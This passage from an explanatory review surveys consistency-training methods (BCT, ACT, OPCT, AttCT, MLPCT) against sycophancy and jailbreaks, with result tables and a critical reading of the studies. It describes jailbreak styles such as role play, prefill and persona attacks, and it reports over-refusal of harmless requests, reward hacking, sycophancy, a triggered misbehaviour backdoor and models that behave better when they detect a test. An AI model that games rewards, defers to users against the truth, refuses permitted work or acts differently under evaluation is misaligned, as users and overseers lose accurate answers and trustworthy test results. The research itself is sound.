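| Average of all eight features not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

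BCT reduced the bias it was trained on by 86% and other biases by an average of 37%. The control reduced the other biases by 12%, so part of the benefit came from further training of any kind. Chua and colleagues had worded the user's suggestion in 64 slightly different ways in the training data. With a single wording, the average reduction in the other biases fell to 20%.

The two weakest results, for arguments and for the order of the options, suggest where the method stops working. Chua and colleagues think that an argument leads the model to copy flawed steps, whereas the other features steer it towards a particular option. Changing the order of the options adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

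### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues used BCT in their 2025 experiments at Google DeepMind and added activation consistency training (ACT). ACT needs no saved answer, because its target is the original model's activations on the clean prompt:

L_ACT = (1/N) Σ ‖h(w) − h₀(c)‖².

Here c is the clean prompt, h is the list of activations at one position and layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model. The sum covers N combinations of position and layer. For example, with two positions, one layer and two activations in each list, if the clean activations are (1, 2) and (0, 1) and the wrapped ones are (1, 3) and (2, 1), the squared distances are 1 and 4 and the loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

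The clean activations stay fixed during training. If they could also change, the model could lower the loss by making its activations similar for all prompts, which would destroy the information it needs to answer.

The positions inside the added text have no counterpart in the clean prompt. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, the model's behaviour diverged, so they apply the loss only to the longest ending that the two prompts share. In "I think the answer is (B). What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5", the shared ending is the whole question. Because the remark comes first, it can affect the activations on every token of the question.

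If the misleading text comes after the question, the ending shared by the clean and misleading prompts may be only the marker that closes the prompt. ACT then has far fewer tokens on which to match activations, although it still reduced jailbreaks of this kind.

### Sycophancy in Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues trained four open-weight Gemma models and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. To save memory, they changed only the parameters of the attention blocks, which let each position draw on earlier ones. For sycophancy, the training questions came from three science and reasoning datasets, and the test questions came from MMLU. The test therefore used new questions but the same kind of misleading text, a user's suggestion.

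"Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. DPO trained the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one. Supervised fine-tuning on stale data used answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier BCT study.

Each cell gives the percentage of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion and then the accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

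| Model | Original | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
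| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT both raised resistance to the suggestion by about 10 to 15 points, mostly without lowering accuracy. The gains were much smaller on Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions before training. BCT raised its resistance by about three points. ACT raised it by 0.7 points, which was within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

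Irpan and colleagues describe training data in which the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model that learned to avoid the user's choice would therefore do well on the sycophancy test, where the user's suggestions are also wrong. The accuracy test would not reveal this because it contains no suggestions. Adding some correct suggestions to the sycophancy test would show whether the model ignores the user's opinion or rejects whatever the user suggests.

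### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They wrapped each request in several ways, such as adding role play or strange strings, or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only cases in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Without the filter, BCT could have trained a model to copy a harmful answer it had given to a clean prompt.

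The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests. XSTest and the part of WildJailbreak used here contain harmless requests that look harmful. The stale data came from the previous model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Method | ClearHarm: attack success (%) | WildguardTest: attack success (%) | XSTest: answered (%) | WildJailbreak: answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
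| Original model | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Stale data | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On ClearHarm, BCT cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over the two tests with harmful requests, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. The model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests after BCT and 88.3% after ACT, compared with about 94% before training.

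Ordinary users would notice a smaller increase in unnecessary refusals, because the harmless test requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones. The estimate is also rough. It rests on only 86 requests from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, and the 95% interval for BCT's average runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response as a refusal or not. When the researchers checked difficult cases themselves, they agreed with 91% of its classifications on harmful requests but only 79% on harmless ones.

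Some BCT settings gave a milder trade-off, with less safety but fewer refusals. Developers also normally train on harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left these examples out to compare the methods on their own. They expect that adding them would fix the over-refusal, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

ACT did much better on some other models. On Gemma 2 27B, it lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. But on Gemma 3 27B, it lowered the rate only from 76.4% to 56.3%. When both methods were applied to Gemini, the average attack success rate was 6.6% and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, about the same as with BCT alone. The ACT part of the loss had a very small weight, so BCT may have dominated the training.

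The test attacks included types used in training as well as new ones. Irpan and colleagues report only combined results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a new type of jailbreak. They also did not test the trained model against attackers who adapted to it.

### Do old answers do harm?

Fresh answers are meant to avoid both outdated guidelines and the weaker writing of older models. BCT avoids outdated guidelines by design, as long as the developer generates new targets whenever the model's intended behaviour changes.

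Training on answers from older models did worse than BCT in some tests and better in others. In the sycophancy experiment, training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT lowered it only to 89.1%. But in the jailbreak experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more willing to help with harmless requests after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after BCT. For Gemma 3 4B, training on old answers lowered attack success on ClearHarm to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, although the model trained on old answers refused more harmless requests.

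Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to cause much damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far weaker and came from a different company, so the sycophancy comparison can't separate the effect of age from the effects of quality and style. After the jailbreak training, MMLU accuracy was consistently lower with old answers than with BCT, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Both versions of Gemini scored about 85%, five points below the original model's score in the sycophancy experiment. If the two tests used the same setup, jailbreak training lowered Gemini's accuracy somewhat with either set of answers.

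### Two methods, two kinds of change

BCT and ACT had similar effects on sycophancy. To test whether they were changing the model in the same way, Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. BCT made the activations on clean and wrapped prompts less alike, although the answers became more similar. ACT made the activations more alike but hardly raised the probability of the saved answers.

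BCT and ACT also produced different refusals. In one jailbreak, the user told Gemini to play a boastful expert and explain how to extract a drug ingredient. After BCT, the model refused directly, while after ACT it stayed in character but described the dangers and legal penalties instead of giving instructions. BCT's refusals were more uniform, possibly because it trains the model to copy particular wording.

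### Practising on the model's own mistakes

BCT saves its target answers before training starts. The model learns to continue each saved answer but gets no practice at recovering from the openings it writes itself after a wrapped prompt, such as "The user is confident that it's C". Refusal training has a similar gap when it covers only the first few words of a reply.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this with a method they call OPCT. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model as it currently is. At every step, the model writes new answers to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and scores each token of those answers. For the token yₜ, the training signal is

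δₜ = log p(yₜ | w, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | c, earlier tokens),

where p comes from the model in training and p₀ from the frozen copy. Suppose the user writes "THE ANSWER IS C" and the model gives the token "C" a probability of 0.6. If the frozen copy, which doesn't see the remark, gives it 0.06, then δₜ = log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes "C" less likely. If both probabilities were 0.6, δₜ would be 0. Averaged over the model's own answers, the sum of these terms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.

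The sycophancy experiment used Qwen3 8B, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B and gpt-oss-20b. The models followed the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. The BRR, which excludes mistakes the models would have made anyway, fell by 36–72% with BCT and 76–85% with OPCT.

In one example, a user claimed that a leading expert had named saturated fat as a risk factor for lung cancer. After BCT, Qwen3 8B recalled the study supporting the correct answer, high-dose β-carotene supplements, but deferred to the expert. After OPCT, it cited the study and chose the supplements.

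The tests were close to the training data. Both used MMLU questions, though not the same ones, and both added suggestions such as personal opinions and appeals to expertise. The suggestions were always wrong, so this experiment also doesn't show whether the model ignores the user's suggestion or deliberately avoids the answer the user chose.

For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b on 100 harmful requests that another language model had rewritten as role play or fiction. When tested on 100 different requests rewritten in the same way, the original models complied with 32–38% of them. Compliance fell to 0%, 4% and 0% after BCT, and to 0%, 0% and 1% after OPCT. These results are too close to show which method works better.

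In a stronger test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write jailbreaks, adapting it separately to each defended model. These attacks succeeded on about 97% of new requests to the original models. After BCT, they succeeded on 12% of requests to Qwen3 4B and 4% of requests to Qwen3 8B. After OPCT, the rates were 0% and 1%. The two methods did about equally well on gpt-oss-20b. These figures imply an average attack success rate of about 5% for BCT, but the paper's abstract gives a defence rate of 87%, which would mean 13%, and its introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate. The size of OPCT's advantage is therefore uncertain.

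BCT and OPCT differed most clearly in their effect on general ability. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on each of three tests covering science, mathematics and instruction following. It kept much more of its ability after jailbreak training with OPCT. Sycophancy training with BCT lowered its scores by 15–35 points, whereas OPCT kept them within about seven points of the original.

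Some of the difference between BCT and OPCT may come from the training settings rather than the methods themselves. In the jailbreak runs, BCT used a learning rate ten times higher than OPCT, so each update could change the model more. On Qwen3 4B, OPCT also went through the data 18 times with eight new answers per prompt, while BCT went through it five times with one saved answer per prompt. Han and colleagues also found that an early sycophancy dataset for gpt-oss-20b contained answers cut off before the reasoning ended. These answers taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed until the researchers removed them.

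OPCT takes longer than BCT because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Three OPCT runs for sycophancy took about 48 hours in total, compared with about 2.5 hours for six BCT runs. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with DPO or with reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers.

OPCT can also add a behaviour instead of removing the effect of a remark. The frozen copy's prompt included a safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the prompt for the model in training contained only a request for a snack recipe. OPCT was better than ordinary fine-tuning at teaching two of the three models to mention relevant dangers, and about as good for the third. The tests covered different subjects from the training data, such as other kinds of hazard. After training, Llama 3.1 8B did somewhat worse on harmless questions about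 the same subjects because it refused some of them.

### Matching attention and MLP states

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention heads determine how much each position draws on earlier positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. ACT compares the running total to which both parts contribute, while *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts themselves.

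Attention consistency training (AttCT) lowers

L_AttCT = average of JS(A_clean, A_wrapped),

where A is the set of weights that one head gives to earlier positions and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose a head gives most of its weight to the key word of a question, but moves it to the user's opinion when the prompt contains one. The loss is then high, and training moves the weight back.

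MLP consistency training (MLPCT) lowers

L_MLPCT = average of 1 − cos(m_clean, m_wrapped),

where m is the list of numbers inside the MLP. The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Training changes only the attention part, through a small set of added parameters, so the model has to send the MLP similar information from both prompts.

The next table gives averages over five open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The sycophancy columns show the BRR after training divided by the BRR before it, so 0.10 means training removed 90% of the effect. The table omits ACT's jailbreak figure because the paper is inconsistent about whether that experiment included ACT.

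| Method | Sycophancy, separate test questions | Sycophancy, MMLU | ClearHarm: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 35 |
| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 | 36 |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| MLPCT | 0.19 | 0.10 | 37 |
| AttCT | 0.02 | 0.09 | 27 |

All three methods that work on internal states nearly removed the effect of the user's suggestion, while BCT barely changed it on MMLU. None of the methods did nearly as well on a different test, which measures agreement with views that users state about themselves. A model unaffected by those views would agree 50% of the time. Average agreement fell from 90% before training to between 78% and 84% after it.

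Gautam and colleagues' results for BCT are hard to reconcile with those from DeepMind. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind lowered attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% with BCT. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT on the same model, attack success went from 49% to 51%. The two studies used different jailbreaks and different amounts of training. Gautam and colleagues had only 164 usable requests for this model and trained a small set of added parameters for 500 steps. Their version of BCT may have had too little training, so the table is weak evidence that BCT is the worse method.

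AttCT's average also hides large differences. It roughly halved attack success on both Gemma models, from 51% to 23% on the smaller one and from 49% to 24% on the larger. But on Qwen3 4B, which already refused nearly everything on ClearHarm, attack success rose from 6% to 27%. (The next section looks at other cases in which consistency training does harm.)

### New kinds of misleading context

Gautam and colleagues then tried the methods on four other problems. In persona attacks, the prompt lists harmless-looking facts from the life of someone like Hitler, and the model starts to answer as that person. Prefill attacks are the forced openings described earlier. In the frustration test, the user rejects every answer for 20 turns, after which Gemma models often write text that resembles distress.

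The table gives the rates of unwanted behaviour in percent. For prefill attacks, it gives the rise in compliance caused by the forced opening, in percentage points.

| Test | Original | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a harmful persona after 32 facts | 93 | 0 | 39 | 49 | 0 |
| Prefill attack, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 0 | 50 | 46 | – |
| Prefill attack, Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 0 | 80 | 36 | – |
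| Distressed text at turn 20, general requests | 62 | 0 | 90 | 85 | 89 |
| Distressed text at turn 20, maths puzzles | 89 | 0 | 87 | 91 | 95 |

BCT did best here. In the prefill test, this is because the forced opening comes after the prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical with and without the attack, and ACT and AttCT have nothing to correct. MLPCT has the same problem, and on its own it made the model perform worse. Gautam and colleagues therefore combined it with BCT, and the combination stopped the attacks as effectively as BCT alone.

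Unlike the original method, the BCT used against prefill attacks pushed the model's next-token probabilities at every position in the forced opening towards those the model would have had at the start of a reply. The training also included some ordinary refusals. The model thus learned to begin a refusal in the middle of a harmful reply, as in the earlier training method against shallow refusals.

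In the frustration test, the problem builds up over the whole conversation, and most of that conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt. But BCT only needs a calm reply as its target. Gemini Flash had rewritten some of these replies to suit the tone, so they were not purely the model's own. The system prompt also gave the model a command to delete itself. On general requests, the model issued this command in 42% of conversations before training and 2% after BCT.

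When Gautam and colleagues trained a model with BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it adopted none of the 44 personas in the test. This apparently strong generalization may come partly from the model learning fixed answers, because the training questions included all four test questions. With MLPCT, the model also adopted none of the personas, but its answers to the questions about values became worse, even when the facts described harmless people such as Marie Curie.

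The fourth problem arises when developers fine-tune a model on harmful advice, for example about dangerous sports. If a system prompt describes the harmful behaviour during that training, the model behaves normally without the prompt, but restoring the prompt can bring the behaviour back. In three models trained on the sports advice, the behaviour came back in 29–40% of responses. Gautam and colleagues saved up to 200 of each model's normal responses and used BCT to train the model to give the same responses with the system prompt present. The rate fell to nearly zero.

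For the sports advice, rewordings of the system prompt and indirect hints produced harmful responses at most 3% of the time. The results were similar for medical and financial advice, except that a general instruction to be malicious still had a noticeable effect. The developers had created the trigger themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that BCT can remove an unknown one.

In a shorter account of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues suggest matching internal states when the misleading text surrounds a question that also appears in the clean prompt, and using BCT when the problem develops over the reply or conversation. The DeepMind jailbreak results don't fit this rule, because BCT beat ACT even though the attacks mostly put text around a request. Training with several methods, either together or in sequence, did not improve on using one.

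Measurements inside Gemma 3 4B support the distinction between the two kinds of method. Gautam and colleagues calculated the average change in activations that each method caused. In the middle layers, the changes from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.75 to 0.79. The change from BCT was almost unrelated to the others in those layers and pointed partly the opposite way in later ones. This is consistent with the different loss curves that Irpan and colleagues found for BCT and ACT.

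### Training on one threat, testing on another

A developer can't train a model on every misleading text that users or attackers might invent, so it matters whether the training carries over to kinds of text it didn't cover. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B and found that BCT on jailbreaks alone reduced the effect of a user's suggestion on the model's answers to the separate test questions to 42% of its original size.

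They see this as a sign that the two problems share a structure. But it's strange that the jailbreak training reduced sycophancy without reducing jailbreaks, and that it did so more than BCT on sycophancy itself, which lowered the effect only to 0.66. The jailbreak training may have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions in some other way.

MLPCT trained on sycophancy lowered the effect of prefill attacks from 52 to 34 points but made the distressed text in the maths puzzles worse. The result for BCT trained on frustration is unclear because the paper reports the same figures with opposite meanings. In the main comparison, the success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm rises from 49% to 87%, which the paper attributes to the model learning to stay engaged when it should refuse. In the appendix, the share of harmful requests the model refused rises from 49% to 87%. Only the original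 responses could show whether the training weakened or strengthened the model's refusals.

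## When making a model more consistent makes it worse

Consistency training improves a model only if the answers it learns to repeat are good and the differences it learns to ignore are superficial. Training on bad answers can make an occasional fault frequent, and a model trained to ignore meaningful differences overlooks information it needs.

### Training faulty models to be consistent

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models a known fault on purpose and then measured whether consistency training made it more or less common. Both work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and they presented the study at ICML 2026. They chose four faults:

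- Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task, for example by writing code that only works on the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow subject, here risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut. These models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance.
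- The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors. About 20 training examples were enough to teach this, although the users in those examples were always right.

Africa and Mani gave each fault to five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, and to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B with one seed each. That makes 27 models per fault and 108 altogether. The experiments had three phases:

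1. Fine-tune a model until it shows the fault.
2. Have the faulty model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into training labels.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on those labels and measure the fault again.

Five of the seven methods follow this plan. Self-Confidence draws three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Diverse-Decoding produces three answers with different procedures for picking tokens, and a separate ranking model chooses one. Multi-View Consistency has the model give a direct answer, an answer with reasoning and an answer in a structured format, then keeps the direct answer if it agrees with either of the others. Self-Refinement has the model revise its own draft. Self-Rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of the answer. The other two, BCT and ACT, train on pairs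 of clean and wrapped prompts.

Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding don't compare answers to related questions, so the study uses "consistency" to mean more than invariance to superficial changes.

### What happened to the faults

The table shows how much each fault changed, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion parameters. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs, which the paper does not give for BCT and ACT.

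| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 ± 13.0 | 0.0 ± 2.3 | +2.2 ± 7.8 | +4.2 ± 12.0 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 ± 28.6 | +0.2 ± 1.6 | −3.9 ± 12.1 | −1.7 ± 15.4 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 ± 15.6 | −1.4 ± 1.7 | +2.5 ± 9.0 | +4.2 ± 14.7 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 ± 13.0 | −5.3 ± 5.9 | +0.1 ± 11.7 | +7.8 ± 16.8 |
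| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 ± 12.5 | −1.9 ± 3.3 | −2.7 ± 10.5 | +6.0 ± 13.9 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |

Before consistency training, the average rates were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 40% for the spurious correlation and 78% for sycophancy.

Because the spreads are so large, Africa and Mani mainly counted the runs in which each fault became less common. Over all methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, and sycophancy in only 25%. The spurious correlation fell in half the runs, as it would by chance.

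Over the five methods that produce labels, sycophancy rose by about 4 points on average, largely because of one model. It rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training as a chatbot, so the average change in the other four models must have been close to zero. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the change was −0.2 points. The count of runs also doesn't distinguish a rise in sycophancy from no change. The danger seems greatest for developers who apply these methods before training a model as a chatbot.

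BCT and ACT had the largest effects, but their results are also the hardest to interpret. ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs and BCT in 19, perhaps because they damaged the models too badly for them to game a score. An appendix gives average MMLU scores of 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other methods. The appendix's breakdown by model doesn't match these averages, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

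The prompt pairs for sycophancy are also a problem. According to the appendix, both methods matched the model's computations over the overlapping end of the two prompts. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while in the wrapped prompt a user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. The two prompts end in different sentences, so it is unclear what the training was matching. ACT still increased sycophancy fairly reliably, lowering it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT lowered it in 7 of 20, which could be chance.

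The results also varied with model size. In the 70B models, the five label methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, but reduced emergent misalignment in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out exploits more coherently. These results are exploratory because there was only one seed per model, but they give developers a reason to test a method at the model size they intend to release.

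### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Several consistency methods produce k answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about when this selection increases bad behaviour. Let

η(s) = P(the answer is bad | its score is s).

If η never falls as s rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be bad as a random one, and a larger k never lowers that risk. If η never rises, the reverse holds.

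Suppose 30% of a model's answers are bad and k is 3. If bad answers always score higher than good ones, the selected answer is good only when all three are good, so it is bad with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. If bad answers always score lower, the selected answer is bad only when all three are bad, which has probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. If the score is unrelated to whether an answer is bad, the probability stays at 30%.

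The proof generalizes this example. The highest of k scores stays below a threshold t only if every score does, so

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)ᵏ.

This is never larger than P(one score ≤ t), so selection shifts the scores upwards. If η rises with the score, its average over the selected answers rises too.

The paper's heading for the proposition uses "iff" ("if and only if"), but the proof covers only the "if". The proof also assumes that the k answers are drawn independently from the same distribution, which isn't true of Diverse-Decoding. The proposition describes the selected answers, while the experiments measure a model trained on them.

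A developer can estimate η before training by sorting answers by score and checking what share are bad at each score level. When Africa and Mani did this, the share barely changed with score in most cases. For Diverse-Decoding on reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70B model, it stayed between 47% and 56%. Selecting by score can't move the share outside that range, but many of the changes after training were much larger than 9 percentage points.

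### The effect of training on the model's own answers

If selection isn't responsible, the change may come from training on self-generated labels. Reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B fell about as much with one answer per prompt, where no selection is possible, as with any larger number of answers. For Self-Rewarding, the reduction was 22% with one answer and 0% with eight.

Africa and Mani also tried greedy self-training, in which the model generates answers by always picking the most probable token, then trains on them without scoring or revising them. Reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the average falls were only 7.1 and 0.8 points. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling by 0.7 points on average. They conclude that training on the model's own answers explains much of the improvement, while selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy.

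The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. In paired comparisons, only Multi-View Consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than greedy self-training, with p = 0.042 before correction for multiple tests. Most of the other methods also sampled tokens at random, so selection was not the only difference from greedy self-training. Choosing answers with an independent reward model gave a similar pattern, but the average rise in sycophancy was only 1.5 points.

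Africa and Mani propose that whether this training weakens or strengthens a fault depends on how stable the fault is. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are good and all alike, while the other 60% are bad in six different ways, at 10% each. The good answer is the most common single answer, so a method that favours agreement will reinforce it. If all the bad answers take the same form, such as "Yes, that's right", the method will reinforce the bad answer instead.

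In support, they found that the labels from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison is between two models, so it doesn't directly show how stable a fault is within one model when the prompt changes. The stability account also suggests that greedy self-training should have increased sycophancy, because it reinforces the most probable answer, but sycophancy did not increase.

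The effect on general safety is unclear. On StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training. The main text treats the increase as more compliance with harmful requests, but an appendix describes higher scores as safer.

### Training only on good answers

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. To guard against this, they trained on a jailbreak only if the model had refused the clean request. Africa and Mani give a related explanation for why their sycophancy results differ from DeepMind's. They say Irpan and colleagues started with normal models, whose clean answers were usually good, while their own models were faulty and often showed the fault in their clean answers. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the example about 56 and 21, where the clean prompt contains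 no opinion to agree with.

To apply the filter, someone has to know which clean answers are good. For jailbreaks this is fairly easy, because the requests come from a list of harmful ones and any refusal counts as correct. Exam questions require an answer key, and for advice or essay reviews there may not be one. Irpan and colleagues describe no such filter for their sycophancy data, so the model's wrong answers to clean questions would also have been used as targets.

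An imperfect filter can still help a lot. Suppose 80% of clean answers are good, and a filter approves 95% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. It approves 76% + 2% = 78% of all answers, and only 2.6% of those are bad, down from 20%. But if the filter is a model with the same fault, it may approve most of the bad answers. It also judges each answer on its own, so it can miss a fault that shows only when someone compares answers to different users.

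Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy through ordinary training before consistency training, then testing for safety again afterward. The contrast between the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports this order, though it involves only one pair of models.

### One word that changes the answer

Even with good targets, a model can learn to ignore too much. Compare these two prompts:

- "Can my daughter eat honey? She is eleven months old."
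- "Can my daughter eat honey? She is eleven years old."

Doctors advise against honey before a child's first birthday because it can cause infant botulism, so the answer to the first prompt is no and the answer to the second is normally yes, although the prompts differ by only one word. "Is honey safe for my little girl, who turns one next month?" shares few words with the first prompt but needs the same answer.

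*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the two errors a model can make when its input is slightly edited. It can be too sensitive and change its answer when the correct answer stays the same, or too invariant and keep its answer when the correct answer changes.

Developers often define "small" by a distance, such as the number of changed words. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if each input is closer to every input with the same correct answer than to any input with a different one. Counting changed words fails this test for the honey prompts. A model trained to ignore any one-word change would give the same answer for the baby and the eleven-year-old. If it were trained to ignore only smaller changes, its answer could still change when the parent rewords the question.

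Experiments on image classifiers that read handwritten digits demonstrated the trade-off. Researchers altered images within the limits that existing defences were meant to withstand, then asked 40 people what the new images showed. In one set, changing about 25 pixels made most viewers see a different digit. An ordinary classifier matched the people's new labels on 80% of those images, while five classifiers with defences against small changes matched them on only 27% to 58%.

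One defence for a digit classifier came with a mathematical proof that accuracy on the test set would be at least 87% even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images altered within that limit, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it defined accuracy as matching the original label, even when the altered image showed another digit.

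Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by comparing it with one known example of each digit and choosing the closest. For language, this means that any general rule for identifying superficial edits must already be able to determine which prompts need the same answer.

Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by using edits that rarely change a text's meaning, such as different separators. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained their defended classifiers on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the classifiers agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended one. Even text edits that look harmless can change the meaning, as when a typo turns "now" into "not" or a program that deletes small words removes "not".

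The evidence for excessive invariance in language models is less direct. Shaib and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept giving the usual fact even when a sentence denied it, and BCT made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods may reduce the models' attention to detail more than their tests showed.

One remedy is to train and test models on pairs of similar inputs that need different answers. Tramèr and colleagues point to work by Kaushik and colleagues (2019), who had people change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. Training on such pairs is not guaranteed to work, since CoIN also trains on contrasting questions and its benefits carried over poorly to new tasks. Testing on them would still expose a model that scores well on consistency by ignoring the difference between months and years.

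### Language and expertise

In the honey example, the important information is in the content of the prompt, but sometimes the form carries information too. For instance, the language of a question is a clue to where the user may live.

Researchers often train multilingual models to represent the same content similarly in every language, so that a fact learned in English is also available in other languages. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han and Agrawal (2025) studied recent methods for doing this in six languages. In all six, the methods improved the transfer of facts but made answers that should differ by language less suited to the local culture, a loss they call "cultural erasure".

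They also found that the two kinds of knowledge responded best to changes at different layers of the model. Adjusting the activations separately at those layers balanced the two better. This suggests that the conflict comes partly from the training method, which aligns everything across languages, and that a developer can align facts without also aligning customs.

Wording can also suggest what a user already knows. A question full of hospital abbreviations probably comes from a clinician, who doesn't need every term explained. A model that learned to ignore all differences in wording would give a clinician and a worried parent the same explanation, which would suit one of them badly. The model should still tell both the same safe dose of a drug. Wording is an unreliable clue, though, because a patient may have copied the abbreviations from a discharge letter, and an attacker can imitate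 a doctor's style to obtain dangerous information.

### Signs that a prompt is a test

The form of a prompt can also reveal that the model is being tested. A model that can notice this and adjust its behaviour has what researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the results overstate how well it will behave in normal use.

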